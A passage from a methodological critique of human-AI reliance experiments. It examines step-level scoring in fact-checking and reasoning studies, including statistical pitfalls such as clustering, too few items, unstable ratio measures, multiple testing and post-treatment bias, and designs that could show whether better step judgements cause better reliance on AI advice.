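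A bad split causes a different problem, which is that the study scores the wrong steps. He and colleagues had to discard most of their candidate claims because of bad splits. That doesn't mean most splits are bad in ordinary use, because they had deliberately drawn half of the candidates from claims the AI got wrong. Even the splits they kept have flaws. One sub-fact about the wild water buffalo combines two claims, that fewer than 1,000 remain and that most of them live in India. A person who calls it false may have doubted either half, so the answer to this step, like a final verdict, doesn't show the intermediate decisions behind it.

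The best remedy is probably to treat the split as a separate step. Before judging any sub-fact, people could say whether the list of sub-facts covers the whole claim and adds nothing to it. Accepting a bad list would count as over-reliance, and rejecting a good one as under-reliance. If the experiment included some bad splits, this would also test He and colleagues' defence, which has not yet been tested.

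### Who decides whether a step is right

In the fact-checking experiment, the correct answer for each claim came from a public dataset, but one of the researchers decided whether each sub-fact was true. The same person judged whether the AI had split the claims correctly and how useful each excerpt was. The paper calls these expert labels and reports no second labeller. One careful reader may be enough to check a sub-fact such as whether an athlete finished fourth in a championship. But whether an excerpt gives "partial" or "full" support is much more a matter of opinion, so a low AR-Evidence may partly reflect reasonable disagreement with the labeller.

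Bogani and colleagues ran into this problem with an established dataset. Its bird labels describe the species, not the individual photograph, so a bird photographed from behind can be labeled as having a striped breast that nobody can see. A person who corrected the AI to match the photograph would be scored as wrong. The researchers avoided this by choosing images in which all the features were visible and checking the labels by hand. They could do little about the emails, because people can reasonably disagree about whether a message creates time pressure. That may be one reason people changed more of the supposedly correct features in the emails (9%) than in the bird pictures (5%).

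The right answer to some steps depends on whether they are scored by what the available evidence supports or by what is true. Mishra and colleagues had three car experts decide whether each asking price was reasonable, but they had no separate labels for the AI's photo-based verdicts. If a car looks spotless but has very high mileage, "reasonable" may be the right conclusion from the photographs even if the price is too high. A researcher scoring that step has to choose one standard, and people who answer well by one will sometimes fail by the other.

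The admissions task may have no correct answer. The AI, trained on biased data, added 11 points for applicants from the United States and took off 4 for applicants from Asia. Of the 48 people who discussed the applicants with the AI, 15 noticed the bias. The weight of advice can measure how far people moved towards those figures, but whether they should have moved at all depends on what counts as a fair admission.

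When a step has a right answer, several people should label it independently, using the same evidence as the participants. Researchers should report how often the labelers agreed, and could calculate the scores with and without the disputed steps. In the fact-checking experiment, changing one label would move a person's AR-Intermediate by only 1/30. But if the new label made one of the AI's four wrong answers correct, it would remove a quarter of the cases that could count toward anyone's step-level RSR.

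## Statistical problems of step-level data

Scoring each step adds data points without adding participants or tasks. In the fact-checking experiment by He and colleagues, the 117 people in the two workflow groups worked on the same ten claims and each judged 30 sub-facts, which produced 3,510 intermediate decisions and 1,170 verdicts. A researcher who treats the 3,510 decisions as independent will be too confident in the results.

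### Many decisions from the same people

Someone who reads carefully on one step will probably read carefully on the next, so the second decision adds less information than a decision by a new person would. The intra-person correlation, ρ, measures this similarity. It is 0 if two decisions by one person are no more alike than decisions by two strangers, and 1 if each person is either always right or always wrong. The cost in information is called the design effect:

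Design effect = 1 + (steps per person − 1) × ρ

If ρ is 0.2 and each person takes 30 steps, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.2 = 6.8. The 3,510 decisions then carry as much information as about 516 independent ones (3,510 ÷ 6.8). Increasing the steps per person to 300 would raise that number only to about 577, whereas doubling the number of people would raise it to about 1,032.

The correlation in this experiment was probably lower. If all decisions had been independent, people's scores on 30 steps would have had a standard deviation of about 0.08. The reported standard deviation of AR-Intermediate is 0.12, which implies a design effect of about 2.2 and a ρ of about 0.04. The 3,510 decisions therefore provide about as much information as 1,600 independent ones. The margin of error around the average score of 0.73 is about 2.2 percentage points, compared with 1.5 when the decisions are treated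 as independent.

The simplest remedy is to calculate one score per person and compare those scores, as He and colleagues did. Clustering is mainly a problem for comparisons between groups of people. It can help when researchers compare how the same people handle right and wrong AI answers, because each person serves as their own control.

### Few claims, however many people

An average per person deals with clustering but hides a second problem, which is that the claims are a sample too. The AI gave wrong advice on only three of the ten, and people's success on those three varied widely:

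| Claim with wrong advice | Right verdicts, Control | Right verdicts, MSTworkflow | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orient Express | 33.3% | 14.5% | −18.8 |
| *Teldenia strigosa*, a moth | 9.3% | 25.8% | +16.5 |
| Travelling Church | 59.3% | 62.9% | +3.6 |
| Average | 34.0% | 34.4% | +0.4 |

He and colleagues conclude that the workflow can be effective when the AI's advice is misleading. The workflow did better than the Control condition on two of the three claims, but much worse on the third. If we treat the three as a sample of all the claims this AI gets wrong, the 95% confidence interval for the average difference runs from about −44 to +45 points. Ten times as many participants would make the estimate in each row of the table more precise but would hardly narrow that interval, since most of the uncertainty comes from having only three claims.

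Psychologists routinely treat participants as a random factor, that is, as a sample from a larger set they want to draw conclusions about. But they often average over the words, faces or other items that participants respond to. This makes false positives more likely, because an effect may come from the particular items chosen. As Wolsiefer points out, such a result applies to new people only if they get exactly the same items. Judd, Westfall and Kenny called the problem "pervasive but largely ignored" in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012), and they explain how to handle it in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (2017).

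Having few items also limits statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect. Suppose a researcher compares steps where the AI is right with steps where it is wrong. The true difference is half a standard deviation, and differences between items account for 30% of all variation. With eight items, four of each kind, the formula from Judd and colleagues gives a maximum power of about 20%, however many people participate. With 32 items, the maximum is about 70%. With three claims where the advice is wrong and seven where it is right, it is just over 20%. These figures are only rough for right-or-wrong answers, because the formula is for scores on a continuous scale.

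Counting steps instead of claims helps less than it seems to. The AI misjudged four sub-facts, but two belonged to the Orient Express claim, so the four came from only three claims.

The remedy is to use more claims, which needn't add work for each participant. Judd and colleagues give the example of 30 people who each respond to the same 15 items. Splitting them into three groups of ten, each with its own 15 items, triples the number of items. The 60 people in one fact-checking condition could likewise have worked on six different sets of ten claims, for 60 claims in all. In the display-format experiment, each person's ten solutions were drawn from a pool of 500.

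Using 60 claims would mean extra work for the researchers, who would need 780 labels at 13 per claim. Only 15 of the 40 candidate claims had a usable split, so they would also have to examine about 160 candidates to find 60. They could instead increase power by choosing very similar claims, but their conclusions would then apply only to claims of that kind.

### Ratios with almost nothing underneath

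RSR, the share of right answers that people keep after wrong advice, is especially unreliable. When three claims come with wrong advice, RSR depends on at most three answers per person, and often fewer, because it counts only claims that the person first judged correctly.

The published standard deviations show how bad this is. Scores between 0 and 1 vary most when every score is either 0 or 1, and the reported figures come close to that maximum:

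| Condition | Average RSR | Reported standard deviation | Maximum for this average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| MST-GT | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| MSTworkflow | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| MSTworkflow+ | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

Nearly everyone must have scored 0 or 1, probably because most people had only one answer that counted. A score of 1 is then very weak evidence about a person, since someone who keeps right answers half the time would score 1 half the time.

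RSR is undefined for anyone with no right first answer on the three claims, and some of the 233 participants probably had none. Yet the correlations and p-values that He and colleagues report for RSR fit a sample of all 233, so the analysis probably assigned a value to those whose RSR was undefined.

The choice of value can make groups that behave identically appear different. Suppose two groups have 100 people each. In group 1, 80 people have one answer that counts, compared with 50 in group 2. In both groups, these people keep their right answer 60% of the time.

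| Treatment of undefined scores | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Count them as 0 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Count them as 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Count them as 1 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

The groups differ only in how often people's first answers were right. But counting undefined scores as 0 makes group 2 look much more over-reliant, and counting them as 1 makes it look less over-reliant.

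Leaving out the undefined scores gives the correct figure here, but it can mislead when the condition affects who has a right answer to lose. Researchers can instead pool all the answers in a group and divide the number kept by the number that count. Pooling gives more weight to people with several such answers, which makes sense because more is known about their behaviour, but the margin of error must still allow for clustering. With any method, researchers should report how many people had zero, one, two or three answers that count.

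Step-level RSR would have the same weakness, since in the fact-checking experiment it could use at most four sub-facts per person. Researchers who want individual scores need many more wrong steps. Those who only want to compare groups can use the model described below, which doesn't require individual ratios.

### High scores from a one-sided test

In the display-format experiment, nine of every ten solutions were faulty, and someone who called every solution wrong would have beaten the average score for all four formats. The score therefore can't show how well people recognise errors.

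Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates two things that accuracy mixes together. Sensitivity is the ability to tell faulty work from correct work. Response bias is the tendency to give one answer more readily than the other, whatever the work is like. Researchers calculate both from the hit rate (H), the share of faulty solutions a person calls wrong, and the false-alarm rate (F), the share of correct solutions the person calls wrong:

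- **Sensitivity:** d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- **Response bias:** c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means the person can't tell faulty work from correct work. The value of c is negative when the person leans towards calling work wrong and positive when they lean towards calling it correct.

If H or F is 0 or 1, z is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which measures how well people distinguish AI teammates from human ones, avoids this by adding 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. For instance, eight false alarms on ten correct solutions become 8.5 ÷ 11, or 0.77.

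Suppose two people, M and N, each check 100 solutions, of which 90 are faulty. With that correction, their scores are:

| | M | N |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty solutions called wrong (of 90) | 88 | 81 |
| Correct solutions called wrong (of 10) | 8 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.17 | 2.35 |
| Response bias (c) | −1.33 | −0.08 |
| Accuracy if half the solutions were faulty | 59% | 90% |

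M and N have the same accuracy, but N is much better at telling faulty solutions from correct ones. M labels nearly every solution faulty, which works only because nearly all of them are. With equal numbers of faulty and correct solutions, M's accuracy would be little better than chance.

The correction doesn't make d′ reliable when a test has very unequal numbers of faulty and correct solutions. In the display-format experiment, each person saw nine faulty solutions and one correct one. Someone who called all ten wrong would have a corrected hit rate of 9.5 ÷ 10 and a corrected false-alarm rate of 1.5 ÷ 2, giving a d′ of 0.97, although they had shown no ability to recognise errors. Including many more correct solutions would fix this.

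The same method works for reliance on advice. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) count following right advice as a hit and following wrong advice as a false alarm. If we include only cases where people disagreed with the AI, the hit rate is RAIR and the false-alarm rate is one minus RSR. Across ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, people who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. These averages correspond to a d′ of about 0.43, which means people could barely tell right advice from wrong, and a c of about 0.63, where a positive value means they were reluctant to follow advice.

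Whether a bias is harmful depends on how accurate the AI is compared with the person. In the model by Berger and colleagues, a neutral bias is best when the two are about equally accurate, and a bias towards accepting advice is better when the AI is more accurate. A study that reports the bias measure c should therefore also report the accuracy of both the person and the AI.

For step judgements, a false sub-fact can be treated as the faulty solution. Someone who accepted every sub-fact in the fact-checking experiment could have had an AR-Intermediate of up to 0.83, but their hit rate and false-alarm rate would both be 0, and d′ would show that they had not distinguished true sub-facts from false ones. Here too, researchers need enough false sub-facts, and this experiment may have had as few as five.

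### Mistakes that spread to later steps

He and colleagues chose largely independent sub-facts and acknowledge that this gives a limited view of multi-step work. In a calculation, each step uses the result of the one before, so a single early mistake can make every later answer wrong.

Suppose someone works through five steps, each using the result of the one before, and performs each step correctly 90% of the time. If a researcher compares every result with the answer key, the first will be right 90% of the time, the second 81%, and the fifth 59%. The average is 74%, which understates the person's 90% accuracy at each step. With ten steps, the average would be 59%.

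Three remedies suit different purposes:

- **Marking each step by its input.** A mathematics teacher often does this by giving credit for a correct method applied to a wrong earlier result. It measures skill at each step, but the researcher has to work out what the right answer would have been after every possible mistake.
- **Correcting the input before each new step.** This makes the steps comparable across people, but it prevents the researcher from observing how mistakes spread, which may be what matters most in practice.
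- **Scoring only the first wrong step.** This suits studies of checking, where finding the source of an error matters more than listing its consequences. It doesn't show how well people judge later steps.

An AI's mistake at one step can also cause mistakes at later steps. When the AI agent chose the wrong itinerary for the trip to Japan, the hotels it then booked could fit that itinerary but still be wrong for the user. Counting both actions as separate AI errors would double the number of cases without adding a second independent test of whether people notice an error.

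People's experience on one task can also change how they approach the next. The standard models described by Judd and colleagues assume no such carryover. Researchers can reduce the problem by giving the tasks in random order and including each task's position in the analysis.

### Many measures, one threshold

Every new level of scoring adds measures to test. If a researcher runs 20 tests at the usual threshold of 0.05 and no real effect exists, on average one test will still come out significant. The Bonferroni correction limits these false positives by dividing the threshold by the number of tests.

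He and colleagues divided 0.05 by three, for their three hypotheses, and used the resulting threshold of 0.017 throughout. But each hypothesis involved several measures, and they also looked for links with trust, mental workload and expertise. The tables for these analyses contain 108 p-values, not counting the follow-up comparisons between pairs of groups. If no real effects existed, about 1.8 of the 108 would fall below 0.017 by chance, on average. If the tests were also independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 84%.

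Of the 108, 36 fall below the threshold, so chance can't explain most of them. But they amount to fewer than 36 separate discoveries. Some are unsurprising, such as the finding that generally trusting people also trusted this AI. Others overlap because final accuracy, agreement and RAIR are all calculated from the same ten verdicts.

A fairer test of the main results uses the 12 p-values from comparing the four conditions, or people with high and low AR-Intermediate, on the six measures of performance and reliance. The Holm method, a less conservative version of Bonferroni, compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 ÷ 12, the next with 0.05 ÷ 11, and so on until one is too large. All eight results that passed the original threshold also pass this test. The small number of claims is a much more serious problem for these results than the number of tests.

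Future studies could avoid the problem by naming one main measure for each hypothesis in advance. "More appropriate reliance" could mean a higher RAIR, a higher RSR or both, and a researcher who chooses after seeing the results has several chances to find support for the hypothesis. Tests on individual steps belong in a separate, exploratory analysis, because testing 30 steps at a threshold of 0.05 would produce an average of 1.5 false positives if no step had a real effect.

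### One model for people, tasks and steps

A mixed-effects logistic model can handle several of these problems at once. It predicts whether a person judges a step correctly. Its fixed effects are the influences a researcher wants to measure, such as the experimental condition, and its random effects account for differences in accuracy between people and in difficulty between tasks and steps.

Let Yₚₜₛ be 1 if person p gives the right answer on step s of task t after seeing the AI's answer, and 0 otherwise. The model is:

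logit P(Yₚₜₛ = 1) = β₀ + β₁Cₚ + β₂Wₜₛ + β₃CₚWₜₛ + uₚ + vₜ + wₜₛ

The logit of a probability P is the natural logarithm of P ÷ (1 − P). It is 0 for a probability of 50%, and about 2 for 88%. The other terms are:

- **Cₚ** is 1 if the person is in the new condition and 0 if the person is in the control group.
- **Wₜₛ** is 1 if the AI's answer on the step is wrong and 0 if it is right.
- **β₁** is the effect of the condition when the AI is right.
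- **β₂** is the effect of a wrong AI answer in the control group.
- **β₃**, the interaction, shows how much the effect of the condition differs between wrong and right AI answers.
- **uₚ, vₜ and wₜₛ** are the random effects for person, task and step. Each has an average of zero.

Suppose the estimates are β₀ = 2, β₁ = −0.2, β₂ = −2.4 and β₃ = 1. For an average person on an average step, the chances of a right answer are:

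| | AI's answer right | AI's answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 88% | 40% |
| New condition | 86% | 60% |

The new condition helps people resist wrong AI answers and lowers their accuracy very little when the AI is right. This benefit would barely show in average step accuracy, because wrong AI answers are rare. If the AI is right on 26 of 30 steps, average accuracy rises only from 81.7% to 82.4%.

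The model doesn't need a ratio for each person, so researchers don't have to invent a score for people without a suitable case. It also doesn't treat 30 decisions by one person as if they came from 30 people. To separate correcting mistakes from keeping right answers, as RAIR and RSR do, researchers can add the person's first judgement and its interactions with C and W.

The model above is still too simple because it assumes that the condition has the same effect on every task. The workflow appeared to help with the moth claim and harm performance on the Orient Express claim, so the model should let the effect of C vary by task. It should also let the effect of W vary by person, since some people are more easily misled than others. Leaving out this variation can make the results look far more certain than they are.

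With only three wrong-advice claims, a statistical model can barely estimate how much the effect varies between claims. In the fact-checking experiment, everyone saw the same AI answer on a given step, so a low score on the four misleading steps may mean that people followed the AI or that those steps were hard.

The first judgements could help separate these explanations, because people made them before they saw the AI's answers. The dataset from He and colleagues is public, so other researchers could fit the model to these judgements in the two workflow groups. If people were already less accurate on the four steps the AI got wrong, those steps were probably harder.

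A better design would show half the participants a right AI answer on a given step and the other half a wrong one. Judd and colleagues recommend this kind of design because the difficulty of each item then cancels out of the comparison. Researchers usually have to plant errors in the AI's answers to do this.

### Why researchers plant errors

As AI improves, wrong steps become rarer and therefore harder to study. In the fact-checking experiment, the AI was right on 26 of 30 sub-facts, or about 87%. The table shows how many steps a person would have to judge to encounter four wrong AI answers on average. It assumes one minute per step, in line with the researchers' estimate of 30 minutes for the longest version of the task.

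| AI's accuracy on each step | Steps needed | Time per person |
|---|---|---|
| 87% | 30 | 30 minutes |
| 95% | 80 | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| 99% | 400 | 6 hours 40 minutes |
| 99.9% | 4,000 | about 67 hours |

Planting errors solves this and gives researchers more control. Zhou and colleagues used solutions with labelled errors of nine types and gave each participant one error of each type. They also kept the solutions to between four and seven steps to test the formats on similar material. With naturally occurring errors, they would have had to find enough examples of each type and locate the faulty steps themselves.

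Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones, because an AI's own mistakes tend to fall on cases that people also find hard. Berger and colleagues studied cases where a person and an AI disagreed and a second person, who hadn't seen the AI's answer, broke the tie. The second person chose the right answer in 71% of cases when the AI was right, but only 47% when it was wrong. Errors planted in randomly chosen steps won't tend to fall on the hard ones, so a study that uses them may overestimate how many real errors people would catch.

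Frequent errors also change how people behave. Someone who finds mistakes in the first three solutions will expect one in the fourth. In the life-support simulation by Manzey and colleagues, students who saw a wrong diagnosis early on were much less likely to accept another at the end. Participants therefore become suspicious in an experiment where the AI often makes errors, and the results may not apply to people who use an AI that is nearly always right.

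Researchers can limit both problems. They can collect real mistakes from current models and show them more often than they would normally occur, which keeps the errors realistic even though their frequency isn't. In a similar approach, He and colleagues chose claims that the AI had actually got wrong, and their error rate of 30% was close to the AI's actual rate of 32% on such claims. Researchers can also analyse the first wrong step each person sees separately, because no earlier error has made the person more cautious.

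An experiment can vary how often the AI errs, for example by showing one group errors on 30% of steps, another on 10% and a third on 3%. If people miss 20% of errors in the first group, 30% in the second and 45% in the third, the first figure would greatly underestimate the share of errors people miss when an AI errs on 1% of steps. The 3% group needs many more participants, because 100 people who each judge 30 steps will see only 90 errors in total at that rate, compared with 900 at a rate of 30%.

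## Do better intermediate decisions cause better final reliance?

In the fact-checking experiment, people who judged the sub-facts more accurately also reached better final verdicts. The link remained significant under the stricter test for multiple comparisons, so it is probably not due to chance, but it may not be causal. If good step decisions lead to good final decisions, designers should help people with the steps, but such help may achieve little if careful people simply do well at both.

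He and colleagues predicted a causal link in their third hypothesis (H3). To test it, they ranked everyone in the two workflow conditions by AR-Intermediate and compared the upper half with the lower half, about 60 people each.

### What the upper half did better

| Measure | Upper half | Lower half | Correlation with AR-Intermediate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.477 |
| Agreement fraction | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.300 |
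| Switch fraction | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.114 |
| RAIR | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.270 |
| RSR | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.089 |

The last column gives rank correlations, where 0 means no link and 1 means both scores rank people in exactly the same order. The correlations for the switch fraction and RSR were not statistically significant, and the other three were.

He and colleagues consider H3 supported. But the higher RAIR links step accuracy only to less under-reliance, and the nearly equal RSR is no evidence that accurate participants resisted bad advice better. In the introduction, He and colleagues nevertheless write that participants' good decisions on the steps "enabled them to detect misleading AI advice".

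Because RSR uses at most three answers per person, we can check this result against all ten verdicts with the formula from Schoeffer and colleagues, which uses final accuracy, agreement and the AI's accuracy of 70%. The Control group's figures come from its results on each claim.

| | Upper half | Lower half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice (7 claims) | 84% | 70% | 86% |
| Rejected wrong advice (3 claims) | 37% | 30% | 34% |

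The upper half led in accuracy by 12 points, and about 10 of those points came from claims where the AI was right. People in this half still accepted wrong advice nearly two-thirds of the time.

The 0.01 difference in RSR has a margin of error of about 0.17 either way, so the true difference could be almost as large as the one in RAIR. Step accuracy may therefore still help people reject bad advice.

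### Other explanations for the link

Skill and effort could raise both scores. Someone who reads the excerpts carefully will judge more sub-facts correctly, and will probably also think harder about the AI's advice. AR-Evidence, the score for labelling excerpts, had almost the same correlation with final accuracy (0.474) as AR-Intermediate did. We would expect this if AR-Evidence and AR-Intermediate both reflect carefulness, but it also fits a causal chain from evidence to steps to verdicts. Adjusting for self-rated fact-checking expertise would hardly help, because those ratings had almost no correlation with final accuracy (−0.083).

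The final answer also depends partly on the answers to the steps, so someone who ignored the AI and worked out each verdict from the sub-facts would still show a link between step accuracy and final accuracy. More accurate people would also agree with the AI more often, even without relying on it, because it was right on most claims.

RAIR avoids some of this overlap because it counts only changes from a wrong first answer to a right one. But people in the workflow conditions went straight from the last sub-fact to the AI's advice, so their first verdicts presumably came from their answers to the sub-facts. Suppose two people wrongly reject a true claim, one after misjudging a single sub-fact and the other after misjudging all three. If each has a 70% chance of accepting the AI's correction on any sub-fact, the first will reach the right verdict 70% of the time and the second only 34% (0.7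 × 0.7 × 0.7). Better step decisions would then raise RAIR even though both people judge advice equally well.

The split also mixes people from two conditions. People who labelled excerpts had lower step scores, so the upper half must contain a larger share of people from MSTworkflow, the condition without labelling. If 60% of the upper half and 40% of the lower half came from MSTworkflow, that imbalance alone would give the upper half a lead of about 0.04 in RSR, which is more than its actual lead. The effect on final accuracy would be less than one point.

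The labelling task provides another test, because the researchers assigned it at random and it lowered step accuracy. If step accuracy mainly protects people from under-reliance, labelling should have lowered RAIR. Instead, RAIR was slightly higher with labelling, while RSR was much lower, which is the opposite of the pattern in the median split. This test can't settle the question, though, because labelling also made the task more mentally demanding, which may have affected the final decisions directly.

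### Comparing the upper half with the Control group

He and colleagues also argue that the workflow can be effective because people with high step scores performed about as well as people in the other conditions. But the half with the higher step scores had an accuracy of 0.70, which only matched the average of 0.71 for the whole Control group, who judged each claim in one go.

Even that comparison favours the workflow. AR-Intermediate is a post-treatment variable. Researchers measured it after assigning people to conditions, so the condition may have changed it. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, but selecting people by what they did afterwards can undo this. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018) warn against this practice in *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment*.

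An invented example shows the problem. Suppose the Control and workflow groups each have 50 careful people, who get 80% of verdicts right, and 50 hasty people, who get 60% right. Neither the workflow nor the step decisions affect the verdicts. Careful people tend to score higher on the steps, so they make up 40 of the 50 people in the upper half of the workflow group.

| Group | Careful people | Hasty people | Right verdicts |
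|---|---|---|---|
| Control, everyone | 50 | 50 | 70% |
| Workflow, everyone | 50 | 50 | 70% |
| Workflow, upper half on steps | 40 | 10 | 76% |
| Workflow, lower half on steps | 10 | 40 | 64% |

The gap between the halves is 12 points, the same as in the real experiment, even though better step decisions would not improve any verdict. The upper half also beats the Control group by six points, even though the workflow has no effect. In the real experiment, the upper half had a similar advantage from selection but still didn't beat the Control group. Like the averages for the full groups, this suggests that the workflow made people less accurate.

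Testing the Control group on sub-facts at the end and comparing only the high scorers would not fix this. Suppose 40 careful and 10 hasty people in the Control group pass such a test. In the workflow group, practice with sub-facts raises those numbers to 45 careful and 30 hasty people. The high scorers then get 76% of verdicts right in the Control group and 72% in the workflow group. The workflow appears to do harm because the extra people it helped to pass were mostly hasty.

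Montgomery and colleagues showed a reversal of this kind in real data. They told a random half of participants that Donald Trump had named a Colorado judge as a possible Supreme Court nominee. This lowered support for keeping the judge in office by 0.21 points on a four-point scale. But among participants who afterwards placed themselves close to the judge politically, it seemed to raise support by 0.26 points. The news had made the judge seem more conservative, so in the group that heard it, the people who felt close to the judge were more conservative than those in the other group.

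Montgomery and colleagues found this mistake in 35 of 75 experimental articles published in three leading political science journals from 2012 to 2014. They add that researchers can't rule out the bias by checking that the post-treatment variable has a similar average in each group.

### Dropping participants and tasks

Researchers can introduce the same bias when they choose which data to keep. He and colleagues recruited 284 people for the fact-checking experiment and kept 233. They excluded people who failed an attention check, had missing data or finished in under 15 minutes. They also excluded anyone who, three or more times, first agreed with the AI's advice and then moved away from it, because they saw this as a sign of unreliable behaviour.

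Someone clicking at random could produce that pattern. So could someone who at first made the same mistake as the AI on all three misleading claims, then spotted the AI's faulty steps and corrected every verdict. The rule would remove this second person even though they used the AI's steps as the designers hoped.

The rule also selects people by their reliance, which the experiment was meant to measure. Anyone it removes disagrees with the AI on at least three of ten final verdicts, so their agreement fraction is at most 0.7, below the average of 0.78. Removing them raises the average, most of all in conditions where people often change their minds.

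The 15-minute minimum may also have affected the conditions differently. The Control group's task was shorter, so hasty participants in that group were more likely to finish in under 15 minutes and be excluded. These exclusions may explain part of the group's lead in accuracy. He and colleagues report the total number of exclusions, but not how many people each rule removed from each condition. Future studies could put attention checks before random assignment, as Montgomery and colleagues recommend, and report results for everyone they assigned.

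In the plan-then-execute study, He and colleagues excluded tasks rather than participants. When they tested whether checking the agent's actions helped, they left out every case in which a participant's edits had made the plan worse. Only the two groups that could edit plans could lose cases this way. The table shows how the share of correct executions changed in those groups.

| Task | Could edit the plan: all cases | After dropping | Could do both: all cases | After dropping |
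|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 75% | 94% | 82% | 88% |
| Flights | 92% | 100% | 90% | 98% |
| TV repair | 36% | 42% | 52% | 53% |
| Average of all six tasks | 47% | 50% | 56% | 58% |

When people had no control, the agent set the alarms correctly 95% of the time. In the full data, letting people edit the plan appears to lower accuracy by 20 percentage points, but the drop is only one point when the harmful edits are excluded.

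He and colleagues avoided that mistake by using the full data to judge the effect of editing. Dropping cases is easier to defend when testing the effect of checking actions, because people edited the plan before they checked anything. But participants knew from a tutorial which controls they would have, and someone who expects to correct the actions later may edit the plan differently. In the full data for the alarm task, the success rate was about 85% whether or not people could check actions. After the exclusions, checking seems to lower it by about six points.

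The researchers also excluded four participants who had more than three low-quality plans. People who couldn't edit had only one such plan, so this rule could remove only those who were able to edit. Excluding so few people probably made little difference.

RAIR and RSR can cause the same problem without any exclusions. Coppock (2019) describes a similar case in which researchers emailed election officials under different names. The officials answered 70.5% of emails from non-Latino white names and 64.8% of those from Latino names. Comparing the friendliness of the replies is unreliable because the name also affected who replied. Similarly, RSR counts only claims that a person first judged correctly, and the workflow may change which claims those are. Final accuracy on all the misleading claims avoids this problem because it counts every answer.

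### Experiments that could settle the question

One approach is to choose at random which of the AI's steps are wrong. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted errors in an AI's reasoning about moral scenarios. Each of their 800 participants saw one scenario with the AI's reasoning and verdict, said whether the reasoning contained an error, and then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

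| Planted error | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

The researchers decided which reasoning contained errors, so these differences are good evidence that errors such as contradictions reduce agreement. They are weaker evidence that *noticing* an error reduces agreement. People who reported an error agreed less with the verdict (correlation −0.29), but someone who dislikes a verdict may look harder for mistakes.

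Park and colleagues also randomly varied the tone of the reasoning. A confident tone made people less likely to report an error but hardly changed their agreement. If noticing errors reduces agreement, the confident tone should have increased it, but only by about 0.15 points, judging by the results for contradictions. A study of this size cannot reliably detect an increase that small.

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) places errors at known steps and asks people to select the faulty step. Their selections can be scored directly, but the study measures reliance by asking people how far they would rely on the reasoning. A fact-checking experiment could record their verdicts instead.

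In such an experiment, a wrong step should not change the AI's verdict; otherwise, people might follow the changed verdict without looking at the step. For example, the AI's verdict on the Travelling Church claim is "false" if one step correctly shows that the emigrants did take slaves with them, even if another step wrongly casts doubt on whether they crossed the Cumberland Gap. Researchers could add that error for half the participants and test whether it makes them reject a verdict that is still correct.

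To test the effect of people's own step decisions, researchers could give a random half of them the correct answer to one sub-fact. Suppose they do this for a sub-fact that the AI misjudged, on a claim where its verdict is also wrong:

| | Right on the sub-fact | Right final verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 60% | 35% |
| Correct answer supplied | 95% | 56% |

The help raises step accuracy by 35 percentage points and final accuracy by 21. Dividing 21 by 35 gives 0.6, so among people whose sub-fact judgement the help corrects, judging the sub-fact correctly raises the chance of a correct verdict by 60 percentage points. This calculation uses random assignment as an instrument, which means it assumes that assignment changes the step decision and affects the verdict only through that decision. It also assumes that the help doesn't cause anyone to misjudge the sub-fact.

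Supplying the answer might also affect the verdict by warning people that the AI is unreliable. A third group could therefore receive the correct answer to a sub-fact that the AI judged correctly. If their verdicts improve just as much, the step itself probably didn't cause the improvement. Researchers should repeat the test on claims where the AI's verdict is right, since the main difference in the median split appeared there. Even then, being told an answer may not have the same effect as working it out.

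Testing people's skill before random assignment would let researchers answer a different question, which is whether the workflow helps skilled people more than others. Because the workflow can't affect a score that people got before they saw it, researchers could safely compare skilled people in both groups. But the test may change how people approach the task. Someone who has just judged 20 sub-facts might start splitting claims into parts even in the Control group, which would hide an effect of the workflow.

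Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2025) study this trade-off in *Priming Bias Versus Post-Treatment Bias in Experimental Designs*. They show that, without further assumptions, researchers can't tell from a test beforehand even whether the true effect is larger or smaller for skilled people. Researchers can instead randomly assign people to take the test before or after the task, then calculate the range of effects that fits the data under stated assumptions, such as that the early test can only improve people's verdicts. Holding the test days earlier may also help. Blackwell and colleagues cite a comparison of several political experiments that found similar results whether researchers asked the background questions just before the treatment or in an earlier survey.

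Mediation analysis tries to divide the workflow's effect on the final decision into a part that passes through step accuracy and a part that doesn't. In its simplest form, the first part is the workflow's effect on step accuracy multiplied by the effect of step accuracy on the final decision. Random assignment gives an unbiased estimate of the workflow's effect on step accuracy if the Control group also has step scores, which it didn't in this experiment. Random assignment to a workflow doesn't give an unbiased estimate of the effect of step accuracy on the final decision, so researchers must assume that they have measured everything that affects both, including skill and effort.

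They can at least report how badly that assumption would have to fail. In a simple linear model, a hidden trait that correlated at 0.52 with both AR-Intermediate and RAIR would account for the whole link between them (0.52 × 0.52 ≈ 0.27). To account for the link between AR-Intermediate and final accuracy, the trait would have to correlate at about 0.69 with both. Ten right-or-wrong verdicts are probably too noisy a measure to correlate that strongly with a general trait, so skill and effort are unlikely to fully explain this second link. The overlap between the steps and the verdict may account for much of the rest.

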